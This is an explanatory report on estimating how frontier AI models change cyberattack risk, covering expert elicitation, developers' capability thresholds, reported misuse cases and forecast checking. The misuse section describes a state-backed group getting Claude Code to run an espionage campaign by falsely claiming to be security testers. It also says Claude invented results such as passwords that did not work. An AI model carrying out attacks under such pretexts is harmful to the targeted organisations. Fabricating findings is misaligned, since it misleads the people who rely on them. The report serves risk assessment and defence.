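In seven of the nine scenarios, the best models of the time increased the expected loss, though no single factor was the main cause in all of them. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the expected loss fell. The fall is probably at least partly an artefact, because Claude often gave narrower ranges than those for the world without AI, which removed some of the very large losses and lowered the average.

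The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. Claude's estimates of those chances were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. A minority of very large losses raised the average of the humans' distribution above at least three quarters of the simulated losses.

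Multiplying uncertain factors quickly widens the range of the estimate. Suppose each of the four factors has a range from a third of the best guess to three times it. If the errors are independent, the range for the product runs from about a ninth of the best guess to nine times it. If an expert who overestimates one factor overestimates all four, the product could be 81 times too high.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the model and that defenders don't improve in response, and both assumptions raise the estimate. They suggest multiplying the estimate by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. In the bank example, this lowers it from six extra attacks to 0.6.

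### Acting on a capability threshold

Most developers decide how to protect a model by setting a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger protection, rather than by estimating expected harm. Anterola et al. and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) compare frameworks that define this threshold differently.

| Company | Trigger in its framework |
|---|---|
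| OpenAI, "Critical" level | The model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Magic | Attacks become ten times cheaper |
| Meta | The framework includes flaws that expert teams would need a month or more to find |

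OpenAI's trigger depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the harm the model would add. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no cyber threshold.

A capability threshold lets a developer act quickly. OpenAI tested Astra for a few days and published its warning on 7 August 2026, the day after reaching its conclusion. It paused internal work that used the model without meeting stricter security rules, and it began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It didn't have to wait weeks or months for an expert study like SaferAI's, or guess how many criminals would use Astra.

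But a threshold doesn't tell a developer how much protection is enough. Murray and colleagues argue that a company can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk if it hasn't measured that risk. A threshold based only on capability also treats a model the same way whether 20 vetted customers have it or anyone can download it, although the expected harm is very different.

Anterola and colleagues give a useful but fragile estimate of the harm from releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. On their assumptions, keeping the added harm below $1 billion a year would require the developer to cut attackers' exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access would give, which implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year.

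The FBI counted only $16.6 billion in reported losses in 2024, and the same calculation starting from that figure would allow 45 percent. Reported losses certainly understate actual losses, but the choice of starting figure changes the required safeguards from extremely strict to fairly mild. Anterola and colleagues describe their other inputs as illustrative too.

They therefore base their own trigger on a capability, namely whether a model can complete AISI's range The Last Ones with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. They require the lower confidence limit on its success rate to be above zero to avoid reacting to one lucky run, but a single success in any number of runs meets that requirement. Requiring a lower limit of at least 1 percent would work better, since two successes in ten runs would pass and one wouldn't.

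A developer can use both a capability threshold and a risk estimate. The threshold is better for deciding when to act, because testers can check it before anyone is harmed. The estimate is better for comparing safeguards or ways to release the model, because many of the uncertain inputs are the same for each option.

### What attackers have done with models

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest public case. In September 2025, the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations. The operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences. They chose the targets and approved important steps, while Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic confirmed a handful of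 successful intrusions.

If a handful means four, about 13 percent of the attacks succeeded. That rate doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows how many of the same targets the group would have broken into without Claude. The case is better evidence of how Claude affects the number of attacks a group can attempt. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. If staff time limited the group, the same people could run five to ten times as many attacks.

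In SaferAI's models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of added risk. The espionage case suggests this may be wrong for some groups, though it is only one case. Claude also invented results, including passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its findings, which reduces the time saved.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026, similar methods had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. A Russian espionage group had agents automatically rebuild its malware whenever security software recognised it. One criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys. Another attacker started with one stolen developer token and gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

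These cases support the idea that AI reduces the resources attackers need in many phases of an attack. Anthropic considers this a greater danger than the mass production of exploits. Some attackers also used stolen keys to other companies' AI accounts. A test of whether a new customer can misuse a model would not cover this route.

Governments have also become more worried. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats (Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). *5 Takes on Mythos* (foxphilip) notes that the International AI Safety Report treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical in 2025 but discussed real incidents in 2026. These are informed judgements, but a tester can't derive an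 attack rate from them.

### Why published cases are a biased sample

A company sees misuse only of its own models, catches only some of it and publishes only some of what it catches. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned others too, but these were the cases with enough detail to analyse, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026). Anthropic's September 2026 report covers cases that the company describes as its most notable and novel, not as typical.

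Suppose, for example, that 200 criminals use a model as an autonomous agent and 800 only ask it questions. The company catches half of the criminals using agents, because thousands of rapid requests are easy to notice, but only 5 percent of those asking questions. Its records therefore contain 100 autonomous attackers and 40 others. Readers would conclude that 71 percent of criminals use autonomous agents, when the true figure is 20 percent.

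Other gaps make AI-assisted crime look rarer than it is. Nobody monitors what criminals do with a model on their own computers, and victims may hide an attack to protect their reputation. Victims also seldom know whether the attacker used AI, and the model's developer may see the AI use but not the damage.

### What the Mythos review found

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a large improvement in both finding and exploiting software flaws. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered the public evidence on each skill. It combined about 15 benchmarks, which mostly measure exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

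Some sceptics had concluded that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI found that this was because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and because several benchmarks were so easy that they could not separate strong models.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 3.6 times as many serious flaws as the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations that used the model to secure their software. If organisations spent four times as much on the search, they found slightly fewer flaws per dollar than before. Separating the effect of the model from that of the extra spending would require testing an older model with the same budget on the same code.

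The curl project, whose code is among the most heavily checked in the world, allows a partial comparison between Mythos Preview and earlier tools. Its developers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. This is a hard test because the developers had already fixed the flaws that earlier tools could find, but it suggests that Mythos Preview found few flaws that those tools couldn't. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

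The two findings affect different parts of a risk estimate. Better exploitation raises the chance of success against organisations that are slow to install updates. Better discovery would give attackers more unknown flaws to use, but the evidence for a large increase in discovery is weak.

### When attackers don't use a new ability

A month after the announcement, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the early fears looked exaggerated. But Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations, so that month is little evidence of what criminals would have done with it. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its Mythos-class models up to August 2026, but this could reflect restricted access, strong safeguards or undetected misuse.

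People with access to a model still need time to turn its abilities into an attack. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes early users who had to direct the models and check their results. Criminals would have to learn to do the same, and many would probably wait until someone sold them a finished tool.

Some criminals may never bother with zero-days. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that those who attack whoever is easiest don't need them, because flaws that are years old still work. As of September 2026, he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days. He also complains that Booz Allen's ranking of models leaves out the cost of the attacks, which could determine whether criminals adopt them.

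The choice depends on profit, which a success rate doesn't measure:

expected profit per attempt = chance of success × gain − cost.

Suppose an old phishing method costs $100 per attempt and works 2 percent of the time, and a success is worth $20,000. The expected profit is $300 per attempt. An AI-built zero-day attack that costs $2,000 and works 10 percent of the time only breaks even, so a sensible criminal ignores it even though it succeeds five times as often. If its cost falls to $500, the expected profit rises to $1,500, and the criminal has a good reason to switch. Better defences could also give the criminal a reason to switch by making the old method fail.

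Criminals' adoption of AI could be sudden, so low use today is a poor guide to use next year. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out a whole attack for them. Testers can help forecasters by publishing the cost of a successful attack next to the cost of the cheapest existing method.

### Forecasts that someone could check

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Checking this requires a record of forecasts made in advance. An entry for the hypothetical bank might look like this.

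| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Event | A theft of at least €5,000 through the public payment page |
| Forecast | 16 thefts, with an 80 percent range of 11 to 21 |
| Forecast without the new model | 10 thefts |
| Factors | 20 gangs, ten attempts each, 8 percent success |
| Model and access | Which model, who can get it and which safeguards it has |
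| Source for the outcome | The bank's records of successful and blocked attempts |
| Unclear cases | An outside auditor decides |

The bank should check each factor as well as the total. If it expected 200 attempts at 8 percent and got 400 at 4 percent, the total would be right even though both assumptions were wrong.

A single bank will also struggle to tell a real effect from luck. If the true average is ten thefts a year, there will be 16 or more in about one year in 20. If twenty similar banks pooled their records, they would expect about 200 thefts a year, and chance alone would be very unlikely to produce 320. The evidence would be somewhat weaker if gangs attacked several banks in the same way. The banks would also need to allow for other changes, such as new defences, before blaming the model.

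SaferAI's pilot shows why a forecast needs a source for the outcome. It gave a 40 to 65 percent chance that the malware step would succeed once models could solve practically all of Cybench. Mythos Preview had essentially reached that level by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. But nobody can score the forecast, because there seems to be no public record of how often criminal groups fail at this step.

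Forecasts of capability are easier to check. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The first estimate implies 2.8-fold growth over a year, and the second 5.9-fold. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Anyone who used the first estimate in a risk model would now know that it was too low.

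*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a similar check for uplift. Researchers would use past trials with people to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, predict each new model's uplift from its scores, and run new trials as spot checks. If they publish each prediction before the trial begins, every spot check also tests the forecasting method.

Records of actual harm will have to come from several places. AI developers could share how many accounts they banned and what the users were trying to do, including attempts that failed. Insurers and companies that investigate break-ins could report how far attackers got, and regular surveys could reach victims who never went to the police. To connect AI use with damage, a trusted body would have to match the developers' records with the victims' without making either public.
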